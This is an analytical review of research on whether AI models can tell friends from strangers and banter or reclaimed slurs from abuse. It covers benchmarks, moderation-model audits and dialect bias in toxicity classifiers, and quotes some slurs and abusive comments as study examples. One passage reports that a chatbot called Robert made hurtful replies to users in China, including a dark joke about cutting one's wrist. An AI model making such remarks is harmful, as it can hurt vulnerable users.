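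The transcripts gave the models some information about the relationship, but not enough to beat a constant guess on accuracy. The best text method scored 62.5 percent on macro F1, while always answering "familiar" would score about 42 percent. Macro F1 averages the separate F1 scores for acquainted pairs and strangers, so a method can't score well by ignoring the smaller group.

That best text method used three copies of GPT-5 mini, which submitted rival answers to a judge that eliminated the weaker ones. A single copy scored 67.7 percent. GPT-5.4, a newer model, scored 65.7 percent, and 62.2 percent at its highest reasoning setting. Guan and colleagues suspect that the task depends more on combining faint clues than on long deduction. However, they report only accuracy for this comparison, so GPT-5.4 may simply have answered "stranger" more often as it reasoned more, which would lower its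 accuracy on this mix of conversations.

Models were much worse at naming the relationship. Among people who did know each other, the best text method correctly labelled 67.8 percent of conversations between friends but only 2.9 percent of those between family members. Some of those errors may be harmless, because the models could also choose narrower labels such as "siblings". Still, these guesses are too inaccurate for a moderation model to rely on when applying different norms to siblings, couples and coworkers.

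The task is difficult for people too. When 27 English speakers judged 50 of the conversations, their individual answers were right 70.6 percent of the time with text and 67.8 percent with audio. In that sample, always answering "familiar" would have scored 74 percent.

### What voice and video add

Conventional speech classifiers did much better than the general-purpose models. In *DyShip*, Sturges, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) trained them on more than 41,000 labelled conversations from the collection and tested them on 607 others. The best one worked from spectrograms, which show how a sound's energy is spread across pitch and time. It recognised familiarity with 87.8 percent accuracy and a macro F1 of 83.8 percent, compared with 74.0 percent accuracy for the general-purpose audio models, which had no special training.

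It isn't clear what the classifier learned. It scored each stretch of speech separately and then averaged the scores, so it had no direct information about who interrupted whom or how fast they replied. It may have picked up on people sounding different when they talk to friends. The two groups may also have differed in something irrelevant, such as the rooms they recorded in, though FriendBench controlled for that by balancing the sites. The test conversations came from only 55 pairs, about 11 conversations each, so a few unusual pairs could change the result a good deal. Sturges and colleagues acknowledge this and want to test other collections.

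Their figures for family relationships show again how accuracy can mislead. The best single classifier was right 85.2 percent of the time about whether two people were related. But if the test set contains the same 102 family conversations that Guan and colleagues counted, a classifier that always answered "not related" would score 83.2 percent.

An onlooker needs to know more than whether two people have met. *PIVOTS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used 191 videos to test models on finer judgements, including how equal two people are in power, how warm they are, and whether they are cooperating or competing. Models rated each person's view of the other on a five-point scale, so random answers would be right 20 percent of the time.

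Sound helped most when people were expressive. On clips of lively everyday scenes, removing it from the model Qwen3-Omni-30B lowered average accuracy from 40.9 to 32.6 percent. Accuracy fell more, from 48.0 to 32.8 percent, on rating cooperation versus competition, which is the rating closest to telling banter from a quarrel. On a second set of more restrained conversations from YouTube, removing the sound lowered average accuracy by only 1.8 points. Sound may therefore be little help in recognizing deadpan teasing, like the insults that Butler's poker players exchanged with straight faces.

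Adding video to the transcript helped less, improving a related model's average accuracy by about 3 points on both sets. When the researchers replaced revealing words such as "father" and "boss" with neutral ones, adding video raised accuracy by 6.9 points on the lively clips but lowered it by 1.4 points on the restrained ones.

GPT-5 scored highest overall, at 56.9 and 58.9 percent. Its lead is hard to trust because GPT-5 also drafted the answers, and human annotators changed about a quarter of them. Zhang and colleagues warn about this.

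### The same words with different names

Transcripts and user profiles often contain names, and names alone can change a model's prediction of the relationship. In *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024) replaced the characters' names in film dialogue between men and women, then asked Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2 what the relationship was.

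The models recognised romantic relationships less often when both names were of the same gender, and the smaller Llama 2 recognised them least often when both were men's names. The models also missed more romances when at least one name was Asian. When both names were Asian, the smaller Llama 2 found 68 percent of the romances, its lowest result for any combination of races. It found 71 percent when the letters X and Y replaced the names. The researchers found no strong evidence of a bias against interracial couples as such.

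A further test suggests why Asian names had this effect. A simple classifier using the smaller Llama 2's internal representations of names could identify the gender of White names almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing with Asian names. The model may have relied on cues that one name was a man's and the other a woman's when it answered "romantic".

A platform that excused insults between partners on the basis of such guesses would protect some couples less than others. It would be more likely to miss that two men who call each other idiots over the washing-up are a couple. The evidence is limited, though, because all three models are now old and none of the film dialogue came from same-gender couples, who might talk differently. The experiment also tested only romance, so it doesn't show whether names affect guesses about whether people are friends or strangers.

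### Is rudeness a sign of friendship?

According to Leech's banter principle, the target of an insult that the speaker plainly doesn't mean can infer that the two of them are close. For an onlooker, a rude remark is evidence of friendship only if friends make that kind of remark more often than strangers do. If friends make it twice as often, hearing it doubles the odds that the two people are friends, but if strangers make it more often, hearing it lowers those odds.

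One dataset seems to support the short cut strongly. Xu and Cassell (2017), in *Statistical Verification of Computational Rapport Model*, analysed recordings of pupils aged 12 to 15 tutoring each other in algebra. They report "invading" breaches of social norms, such as teasing a partner or insulting their maths, in 432 of 973 cases between friends and 1 of 237 between strangers. At face value, such behaviour was about 105 times as likely between friends.

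Each "case" is a 30-second slice of conversation from one of only six pairs of friends and six pairs of strangers, so a few cheeky pairs could account for many of the 432. The numbers also exclude most of the recordings. Each pair had five hour-long sessions, which gives about 3,600 slices per group, but only roughly 27 percent of the friends' slices and fewer than 7 percent of the strangers' remained. Xu and Cassell dropped slices with none of the conversational behaviours they were studying, as well as every slice that observers had rated below 5 out of 7 for rapport, meaning how well the pair were getting on.

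The rapport rule exaggerates the contrast. If a stranger's insult soured the mood, the rating would probably have fallen and the slice would have dropped out of the count. The figures suggest that, in this small group, friends who were getting on well often teased each other, while strangers who were getting on well hardly ever did. They don't measure how often strangers are rude in general. The paper also gives inconsistent totals, referring elsewhere to 1,860 slices.

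The setting matters too. These strangers sat together in front of cameras and had to keep meeting for five weeks, so they had good reasons to be polite. A stranger online can insult someone and never deal with them again.

The pattern was the opposite on Twitter. Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021), in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, studied 1.18 million conversations involving news outlets and candidates in the 2018 US midterm elections. In the news conversations, when a post was not toxic, the chance of a toxic reply was 0.18 if neither user followed the other and 0.12 if they followed each other. If half of all repliers were mutual followers of the person they answered, a toxic reply would lower the chance that its writer was a mutual follower from 50 to 40 percent. Toxic replies were also rarer between users who followed many of the same accounts.

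Saveski and colleagues used Perspective's scores to decide which replies were toxic. Those scores ignore the relationship, so some of the toxic replies between mutual followers may have been banter rather than abuse. Political arguments also attract hostile strangers, and people who follow each other aren't necessarily friends. When Altenburger and colleagues compared public comments on Facebook, close friends' comments scored slightly higher for insults than strangers' did. Rudeness can therefore be strong or weak evidence of friendship, or evidence against it, depending on where it happens.

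Even where friends are ruder to each other on average than strangers are, it is risky for a moderation model to infer friendship from the insult itself. If the model treats an insult as a sign of closeness and then excuses it because the two people are close, a stranger can get leniency by being ruder. The model needs evidence of the relationship from outside the disputed message.

### Inferring closeness from patterns of contact

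One independent source of evidence about a relationship is the record of who contacts whom. Some platforms already use such signals, despite privacy objections. Much of the research concerns tie strength, a sociological term for how close a relationship is. Trusted friends and relatives are strong ties, and acquaintances are weak ones.

In *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media* (2009), Gilbert and Karahalios asked 35 people, mostly from the University of Illinois, to rate their relationships with randomly selected Facebook friends, which produced ratings of 2,184 friendships. For each friendship, a program collected 74 measures, such as the number of days since the two last communicated, the words they had exchanged in public posts and how many friends they had in common.

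The researchers fitted a model that was essentially a weighted sum of these measures, plus terms for combinations of them and for how close the user was to the pair's mutual friends. On a scale from 0 to 1, its estimates were off by about 0.1 on average. It correctly classified 87.2 percent of friendships as stronger or weaker than average. One of the most informative facts was whether the two had ever communicated on Facebook, since people don't talk to most of their online "friends".

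The 87.2 percent figure is probably too high for new users, because Gilbert and Karahalios tested the model on the same friendships they had used to fit it. *Predicting Tie Strength with the Facebook API*, a later study of 1,728 friendships, distinguished strong ties from weak ones with only 65.9 percent accuracy. The gap may be partly because it used just 18 measures. It separated very strong ties from all the rest with 86.3 percent accuracy, but that task is easier if very strong ties are rare.

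Simple measures may be enough to find someone's closest friends. In *Inferring Tie Strength from Online Directed Behavior*, Facebook users named their closest friends in real life, and how often two people interacted on the site predicted these friendships much better than facts about either person. Private messages were not necessarily more informative than public contact, which matters for platforms that can't or shouldn't read private messages. Gilbert later built the Facebook model into a Twitter application that estimated more than 200,000 relationships in 52 countries, and found that the model largely worked there too.

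Contact records are harder to fake than a user's own description of a relationship. A harasser, for example, can't produce years of friendly replies from the target.

The records can still mislead, as interviews about the Facebook model's worst errors showed. One participant rated a school friend 0.96, but the model estimated 0.47 because the two mostly kept in touch by phone, email and instant messaging. A moderation model that relied on this estimate might treat their banter as that of near-strangers. Another participant was close to a neighbour who usually wrote to her from the account of her three-year-old son. The model also overestimated some ties, such as when it gave 0.44 to a man one participant barely knew and had rated 0, because the two had a few dozen friends in common.

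Even a correct estimate of closeness leaves out much of what makes an insult acceptable. One participant felt close to a professor she had worked for, but the professor could probably have teased her more safely than she could have teased the professor. Contact records are also slow to reflect a change in what someone accepts. A couple who separate still have years of messages, shared photographs and mutual friends. If one keeps sending insults and the other keeps replying with requests to stop, each reply adds to the frequent, recent, two-way contact from which the model predicts a strong tie.

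## Audits of how moderation models treat reclaimed slurs and banter

A moderation model usually gets a post without any record of who contacts whom. If the post contains a slur, the model has to judge from the words alone whether the author is abusing someone or using the slur as members of the targeted group sometimes do. Audits have repeatedly found that models do this badly, and several also show how hard the correct answer is to determine.

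*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test of four moderation models on short sentences that nearly all the annotators could classify as hateful or not. The sentences included 81 friendly uses of reclaimed slurs and 144 hateful uses of slurs. Two of the models were versions of BERT, an early language model, trained on different hate speech datasets. The other two were the commercial tools Perspective API and SiftNinja.

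| Model | Reclaimed uses wrongly flagged (%) | Hateful uses flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first version | 60.5 | 60.4 |
| BERT, second version | 66.7 | 41.0 |
| Perspective API | 71.6 | 66.0 |
| SiftNinja | 81.5 | 50.0 |

Every model flagged the reclaimed uses at least as often as the hateful ones, which suggests that the models were reacting to the slur and little else. SiftNinja is the clearest case, because it flagged none of 140 sentences that called a group disgusting or vile without using a slur. The reclaimed and hateful sets use different sentences, so the comparison doesn't prove that the models treat reclaimed uses as worse than hateful ones.

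In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) examined how the author's identity affects whether a slur is judged harmful. They took 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, inserted different slurs, and asked six gender-queer annotators whether each result was harmful. The annotators judged 15.5 percent harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur targets and 82.4 percent harmful if not. The instructions explain part of that gap, since nine of the eleven criteria for harm applied only to authors outside the group.

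The researchers then tested how well five models detected harm in the same posts. On 464 posts whose wording made in-group authorship clear, no model had an F1 score above 0.24. F1 is a poor guide when harm is so rare, and the published recall figures imply that only about 15 of those posts were harmful. GPT-3.5 caught about 14 of them but also flagged roughly 60 percent of the harmless posts. Mistral scored 0.24 after the researchers told it the author's identity and showed it four worked examples. It flagged only about 5 percent of the harmless posts but missed two-thirds of the harmful ones.

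### Twenty-one annotators and three slurs

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, from April 2026, tested whether members of a targeted group agree about such posts. Its 300 posts contain the n-word, the f-word (here a slur for gay men) or the b-word ("bitch"), with 100 for each. The 21 annotators were members of the Black, LGBTQIA+ or women's communities, and each chose a slur that their own community has reclaimed. The researchers recruited them through groups for people who work in AI, and don't claim that the annotators represent their communities.

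Nearly half the posts came from DynaHate, a dataset of examples people wrote to fool a hate speech classifier. Those posts are harder to classify than ordinary ones, and they have no real author whose group membership anyone could check.

The annotators judged whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory, whom it was aimed at, and how the author was using it, for example in a quotation or as sarcasm. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, first supposing that the author was in-group and then supposing that the author was not.

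The table shows their agreement on four of the seven questions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Question | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Report it, if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it, if the author is out-group? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Average over all seven questions | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

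The question about reclamation offered three answers: pride, insular or neither. The main problem was deciding whether a use was reclaimed at all, though distinguishing the two kinds is also difficult. When the researchers merged pride and insular, alpha was still only about 0.10 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word, and it fell to −0.03 for the n-word. All annotators gave the same answer on just 11 to 13 percent of posts.

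Some disagreements were about what a post meant. One tweet said that women "want a lemonade moment", which one reader took as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense. In other posts, the f-slur was British slang for a cigarette or the b-word meant a dog.

Other disagreements were about who counts as in-group. One trans interviewee didn't use the f-word because they saw it as reclaimed by gay men who aren't trans, and so considered themselves part of the out-group. People can therefore draw the in-group's boundary differently, even before they consider whether a particular author is inside it.

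The researchers also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For each post, they took the difference between that score and the share of annotators who would report the post, so a lower average difference means a closer match.

| Slur | Average difference, in-group author | Average difference, out-group author |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| F-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
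| B-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores matched the out-group reading better than the in-group reading for the n-word and the f-word, though the difference for the f-word was negligible. For the b-word, they matched the in-group reading slightly better. Only the n-word difference is large enough to mean much. Every post with the n-word scored at least 0.40, however friendly it was, so Perspective would probably score a Black user's use of the word to greet a friend as if it were abuse from a stranger.

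### What low agreement does to a "correct" label

Audits usually take the majority vote of a few annotators as the right answer. If 60 percent of a community would call the slur in a post reclaimed, a random panel of five members would reach the opposite verdict about 32 percent of the time. Audits using such panels would mark a model wrong on that post equally often, even if the model always gave the community's majority view.

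Better information would remove some of the disagreement, such as when two annotators differ only because one imagines a gay author and the other a straight one. But agreement never rose above 0.25 even on the questions about reporting, which specified the group to assume. Knowing the author's group clearly isn't enough, although the annotators also lacked the earlier conversation and any history between the author and the target.

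The rest of the disagreement seems to be about standards. Two gay men can know everything about a post and still disagree about whether anyone should use the word in public. If two of six annotators want a post removed, the platform has to decide how much a minority's objection should count, however accurate its moderation becomes. One interviewee pointed out that removing a post might spare one person harm but also harm the people who use the word in other ways.

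Researchers can get higher agreement by giving annotators stricter instructions. Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators a detailed list of criteria, and the annotators reached a kappa of 0.80 for in-group authors. The researchers also discarded 88 posts on which two annotators gave opposite verdicts. Such criteria make labels more consistent partly by replacing each annotator's own standard with the researchers', so the higher agreement doesn't show that the community agrees.

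Some errors are clear by almost anyone's standard, such as when a model flags a post about smoking 20 cigarettes because it uses the British slang word for them. Perspective's score for one such post was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it if an in-group author had written it.

### Eight newer models on the same posts

In November 2026, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight possible successors to Perspective on the same 300 posts, with Perspective as a baseline. Four were moderation models: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and AllenAI's WildGuard. The others were general-purpose language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a Llama-based chatbot that the study calls WildChat.

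The researchers used the majority vote on the question about reclamation as the correct answer for each post. They merged pride and insular reclamation into "reclaimed" and treated "neither" as "derogatory". This labeled about 59 percent of the posts as reclaimed.

Across all three slurs, the models' agreement with these labels ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every model scored below zero and the best, Llama 3.1, reached 0.04. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59 percent of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only with a longer prompt that included definitions.

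Models built for moderation were not reliably better than general-purpose ones. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model Google built it on, but WildGuard did worse than WildChat, and LlamaGuard 3 was about level with Llama 3.1. A platform's choice of model could therefore determine whether a reclaimed slur stays up, even under the same written policy.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. LlamaGuard 3 also flagged many reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word, and it usually put both reclaimed and derogatory posts in its "hate" category. Omni-Moderation often gave high hate and harassment scores to posts that most annotators considered reclaimed, but it gave many derogatory posts with the b-word a hate score near zero.

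Chance and Chang suggest that the poor results on the n-word may reflect whose language AI developers have prioritised, but unreliable labels could also explain them. Annotators' agreement on the question used to produce the labels was slightly below chance for the n-word once the two kinds of reclamation were merged. If the majority vote is close to arbitrary, even an excellent model will have a kappa near zero. Annotators agreed most on the b-word, on which the models also did best. The audit doesn't show how much of the difference between slurs comes from the models and how much from the labels.

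### Why definitions helped ShieldGemma's score

ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a post violates a written policy. Its standard hate speech policy names racial slurs. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

A model can gain this much by becoming more lenient towards all posts, even if its judgement doesn't improve. F1 here measures how well the model identifies *reclaimed* posts, which are the majority, so allowing more posts tends to raise it. The following invented counts for 100 posts show how this works.

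| Model | Reclaimed posts passed (of 59) | Derogatory posts passed (of 41) | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 20 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| With the added statement | 38 | 22 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Passes everything | 59 | 41 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

In this example, the model spares 18 more reclaimed posts with the added statement, but it also lets through 12 more derogatory ones. Its ability to tell the two apart, measured by *d′*, stays at about 0.28, so it is only answering "reclaimed" more often. A model that passed every post would score even higher but would be useless for moderation.

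ShieldGemma's scores show a similar pattern. On average, the added statement lowered the estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The study calls this a uniform drop, which is a slight overstatement, since the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts. But the two drops were almost equal for the n-word (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word the drop was larger for derogatory posts, so ShieldGemma did not reliably distinguish the two uses.

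Since the cutoff was 0.5, a fall of 0.13 changes the verdict only on posts that previously scored between 0.50 and 0.63. A platform could get a similar effect by raising its cutoff.

The general-purpose models and Omni-Moderation got a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". This raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation but lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Most of the verdicts that changed for those two went from right to wrong.

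The definitions had a more consistent effect on the models' explanations. Words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", became common when models called a post reclaimed. "Reclamatory", also from the prompt, became the most distinctive term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*. Before the definitions were added, explanations more often cited emoji, hashtags or particular ways of speaking. Moderators therefore shouldn't treat a fluent explanation in the policy's language as evidence that the model understood the post.

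### Did the models answer the same question?

The annotators assumed that the writer was in-group when they chose a kind of reclamation. In the baseline prompt, the models had to say whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, with no instruction to assume anything about the writer. A model that assumed the writer of an ambiguous post was an outsider could therefore give a sensible answer and still be marked wrong.

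Only the longer prompt told models to assume an in-group author. It also introduced the definitions, so it is unclear which of the two produced the gains. ShieldGemma got the extra line of policy instead, and WildGuard, LlamaGuard 3 and Perspective got neither. This mismatch probably made the baseline results look worse than they should, but it can't explain everything, since Llama 3.1 and WildChat did worse after receiving the missing assumption.

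Treating "neither" as "derogatory" causes a separate problem. A post about cigarettes or a dog is neither reclaimed nor derogatory, but a model could also lose a point for correctly classifying it as not hostile.

The researchers also had to convert the models' different outputs into one pair of labels. They counted a flag from LlamaGuard 3 or WildGuard as "derogatory", although a post can use a slur warmly and break some other rule. WildGuard's developers designed it mainly to check what people ask chatbots and how the chatbots respond, so in this test it classified tweets as if they were requests. A platform that used WildGuard this way would still remove the posts with reclaimed slurs, but the result is weak evidence of how well WildGuard does its intended job.

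Omni-Moderation's results are harder to interpret. The study describes the model as returning scores for categories such as hate, but also reports labels and explanations that it generated in response to prompts. The study calls this setup an "integrated configuration". Those written verdicts might not apply to the ordinary scoring service that developers use.

All eight models date from about 2024, and models have improved a lot since then, so the low scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The scores are still relevant to platforms that use these eight models, which are cheap to run on large numbers of posts. Newer models might also make better use of a thread or a profile, but no model can infer an author's identity from a post that gives no clue to it.

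### MultiPRIDE and the value of author profiles

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest, known as a shared task, in which research teams built systems for the same data on reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms. It attracted 19 teams and covered posts in Italian, Spanish and English. For the Italian and Spanish posts, teams could also use the author's profile text.

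Five native speakers labelled each post, and the organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+.

| Language | Posts | Reclaimed (%) | Annotator agreement (alpha) | Best macro F1, post only | Best macro F1, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 19 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| English | 1,711 | 9 | 0.16 | 0.64 | No profiles |

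The best English system used Claude 4.5 Haiku with a database of reclaimed terms. It scored 0.64, not far above the roughly 0.48 a program would get by always answering "not reclaimed".

A model can have a decent macro F1 and still do poorly on reclaimed posts. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) reports an English macro F1 of 0.62, the average of 0.93 for non-reclaimed posts and 0.31 for reclaimed ones. The system found about a third of the reclaimed posts, and about 70 percent of the posts it labeled as reclaimed were not.

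The Italian results look much better, but many of the labels could be predicted from vocabulary alone. A respelled version of one slur for gay men appeared only in reclaimed posts. The organisers counted 456 entries in the Italian test set containing "trans", which is not normally a slur, and only five of those were reclaimed. A system could learn these patterns without identifying why anyone used the words. Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026) found in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* that a simple classifier based on words and letter sequences did well, which supports this explanation.

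The high Italian scores also don't show that the systems were good at separating friendly speech from abuse, because the "not reclaimed" class includes neutral uses of "trans" as well as insults. A system can raise its score a lot by correctly labeling neutral posts that no sensible moderator would remove.

Adding author profiles mostly didn't help, contrary to what theories that emphasize the speaker's identity would predict. Among teams that entered systems both with and without profiles, scores fell with profiles in more than half of cases. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss about 0.15. Teams whose scores fell blamed profiles such as "Music lover" or the name of a city, which added text but no useful information about the author.

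Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, used a language model to estimate from each tweet and profile whether the author belonged to or supported the LGBTQ+ community. They trained a second model on those estimates and combined it with one that detected reclaimed slurs. In development tests, the combined model scored 0.88 for Italian and 0.64 for Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for their simpler baseline. Neither difference was statistically significant.

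Their numbers help to explain why. In the Italian training data, the language model judged 430 authors' posts to show affiliation, but only 207 posts used a slur in a reclaimed way. Even if all 207 were among those 430 authors' posts, more than half of the posts judged to show affiliation would not be reclaimed uses. A gay author may quote an insult, criticise other gay people or use a term neutrally. The guesses about affiliation also drew on the tweet itself, so they partly repeated information the other model already had.

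A failed attempt to use profiles doesn't prove that identity is irrelevant. A short profile is a poor record of identity, and the labels reflect what annotators thought of the post, not what the author meant. If the annotators relied mainly on the text, giving a system more information about the author could make it agree with their labels less often. Guessing people's sexuality from their profiles also raises privacy concerns, and is hard to justify when it didn't improve these systems.

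### Jokes and banter

Banter is harder to audit than reclaimed slurs because researchers can't find it by searching for particular words. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of their test because the people they consulted and earlier research disagreed about when a joke is hateful. That kept their labels clear but removed many of the cases where moderators most need help.

*Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) tested three language models on 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos chosen because they attracted a lot of abuse. Two reviewers classed 1,334 of the comments as harmful, with a kappa of 0.83 before they settled their disagreements. The models judged each comment on its own.

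| Model | Harmless comments flagged | Harmful comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 143 (3.8%) | 212 (15.9%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 354 (9.5%) | 167 (12.5%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83 (2.2%) | 373 (28.0%) |

The models flagged some harmless comments, including exaggerated criticism. GPT-4.1, for example, marked "Can't sing for nothing!!!!" as harmful. Claude's false positives often involved sarcasm, casual profanity or informal roasts. All three models flagged "Y'all are so toxic", which the reviewers thought harmless because it wasn't aimed at anyone in particular.

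The models also missed some abuse phrased as humour. GPT-4.1 missed "every time I see you in the hospital I smile", and Claude missed "Send this man back to Arkham", a reference to the asylum in the Batman stories. Such remarks contain no slur or obscenity, and a reader has to know about the target's health or recognise the reference to see the cruelty. Some were part of a pile-on, which a model can't detect if it sees one comment at a time.

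Claude wrongly flagged few harmless comments but missed the largest share of abuse, while Gemini missed less abuse and wrongly flagged more. A platform that mainly wants to protect banter might prefer Claude, but it would leave up more than a quarter of the harmful comments. In a group chat where only 2 percent of messages were harmful, about 70 percent of GPT-4.1's flags would be wrong, even though its error rates are fairly low.

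These rates don't measure errors on banter. Muminovic doesn't report how many of the mistakes involved jokes, and most people who comment on a popular video presumably don't know its creator. The reviewers, like the models, had no information about any relationship. The models are also several generations old.

Chatbots can also cause harm that passes as a joke. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) examined a chatbot called Robert that replied to people in China. Perspective generally gave Robert's replies low scores for toxicity and insult, but the researchers read a sample by hand and found hurtful replies that the scores had missed, including a dark joke about cutting one's wrist. These replies show that a low score can't rule out harm when the words are casual and the target is vulnerable. The sample doesn't show how often this happened, because it concentrated on cases where users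 had become upset.

Much newer models still make related mistakes, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did with the word "you", but that test didn't cover messages between friends either. To measure errors on banter, researchers would need private messages and separate, confidential ratings from sender and target, much as Kruger and colleagues collected from roommates. They could then count how often a model flags messages the target enjoyed or passes messages that hurt them.

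## Error rates across dialects and communities

A moderation model without information about who is friends with whom may misjudge banter equally often in every community and still burden some communities far more than others, because banter makes up more of their conversation.

Suppose a tool wrongly flags half of all friendly posts that contain a rough word, but no other harmless posts. These friendly posts make up 2 percent of posts in community A and 20 percent in community B, where friends greet and tease each other more roughly. In both communities, 1 percent of posts are abusive, and the tool catches 60 percent of those. With these invented figures, about 63 percent of the tool's flags are wrong in community A and about 94 percent in community B.

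| Per 1,000 posts | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly posts with a rough word | 20 | 200 |
| Friendly posts wrongly flagged | 10 | 100 |
| Abusive posts flagged (of 10) | 6 | 6 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 62.5% | 94.3% |

The tool wrongly flags 1 percent of all posts in community A and 10 percent in community B. The platform could truthfully claim to apply the same rule to everybody, but the rule does A very little harm because its members rarely talk that way. Someone who only counted flags would find 16 in A and 106 in B, and might conclude that B is much more abusive.

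A generally better tool wouldn't close the gap. If it wrongly flagged only a quarter of rough but friendly posts, the error rates would fall to 0.5 and 5 percent, and B's would still be ten times as high. To bring B's rate down to 1 percent, the tool would have to wrongly flag only one in 20 of B's rough but friendly posts.

Communities use rough words at different rates. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, compared Twitter users who wrote mostly in language associated with Black Americans with those who wrote mostly in language associated with white Americans. The form of the N-word ending in "-a" appeared in about 2.25 percent of the first group's tweets and 0.15 percent of the second's. For "bitch", the shares were 1.7 and 0.5 percent. Not all of those uses were friendly, but a tool that flags either word will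 flag the first group more often.

A tool can also widen the gap by misreading a dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap et al. (2019) report that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95, although the two sentences mean the same thing in African American English.

### African American English

Many Black Americans, though not all, use African American English, and so do some other people. Twitter doesn't record which users write in the dialect, so both 2019 studies relied on estimates from a statistical model. The model was trained on geolocated tweets and census data to identify words typical of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods.

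Sap and colleagues trained two classifiers on tweets labelled by crowd workers. The first used about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the second used about 100,000 labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The table shows how often each classifier's output differed from those labels. "Wrongly flagged" is the share of tweets not labelled "offensive" (or "abusive" in the larger set) that the classifier put in that class. "Wrongly passed" is the share of tweets with any of the problem labels, including spam, that the classifier put in none of the problem classes.

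| Dataset | Dialect | Wrongly flagged (%) | Wrongly passed (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | African American English | 46.3 | 1.1 | 94.3 |
| Smaller | White-aligned English | 9.0 | 7.9 | 87.5 |
| Larger | African American English | 26.0 | 4.2 | 81.4 |
| Larger | White-aligned English | 4.5 | 30.5 | 82.7 |

Both kinds of error favoured white-aligned tweets: the classifiers wrongly flagged fewer of them and missed more of those that should have been flagged. Overall accuracy hides this in the smaller set, where the classifier was more accurate on African American English. This is possible because few of the African American English tweets in that set lacked an "offensive" label, at most about 12 percent given the overall error rate of 5.7 percent.

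The large number of "offensive" labels is a reason to suspect that some are wrong. If a crowd worker mistook a friendly greeting for an insult and the classifier repeated the mistake, its answer is counted as correct in the table. So the true share of harmless tweets that the classifier flagged could be higher than 46.3 percent.

Davidson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and ran them on samples from 1.1 million Black-aligned and 14.5 million white-aligned tweets. The classifier with the largest gap labelled 17.3 percent of Black-aligned tweets offensive, against 6.5 percent of white-aligned ones. Another labelled 17.8 percent of Black-aligned tweets abusive, against 8.0 percent of white-aligned ones. A third, trained to detect harassment, had a much smaller gap, labelling 3.2 percent of Black-aligned tweets and 2.3 percent of white-aligned ones as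 harassment.

These are rates of flagging, and nobody had checked which flags were right, so the gap could reflect a real difference in how often the two groups post abuse. For a closer comparison, the researchers looked only at tweets containing the same word. Most gaps shrank, and some reversed. Among tweets with the "-a" form of the N-word, for instance, the classifier with the largest overall gap labelled 57.8 percent of Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 64.5 percent of white-aligned ones. Much of the overall gap seems to have come from how often each group used certain words, as in the invented example. But one classifier was still 2.7 times as likely to label a Black-aligned tweet containing "bitch" as hate speech as a white-aligned one, so other features of the dialect probably matter as well.

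A more basic criticism is that the dialect labels were themselves guesses. The dialect model relies partly on word frequencies, and the abuse classifiers may react to the same words. A single word could then make a tweet count as both African American English and abusive, which would exaggerate the link between the two. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a proper test needs reliable information about the race of the people tweeting.

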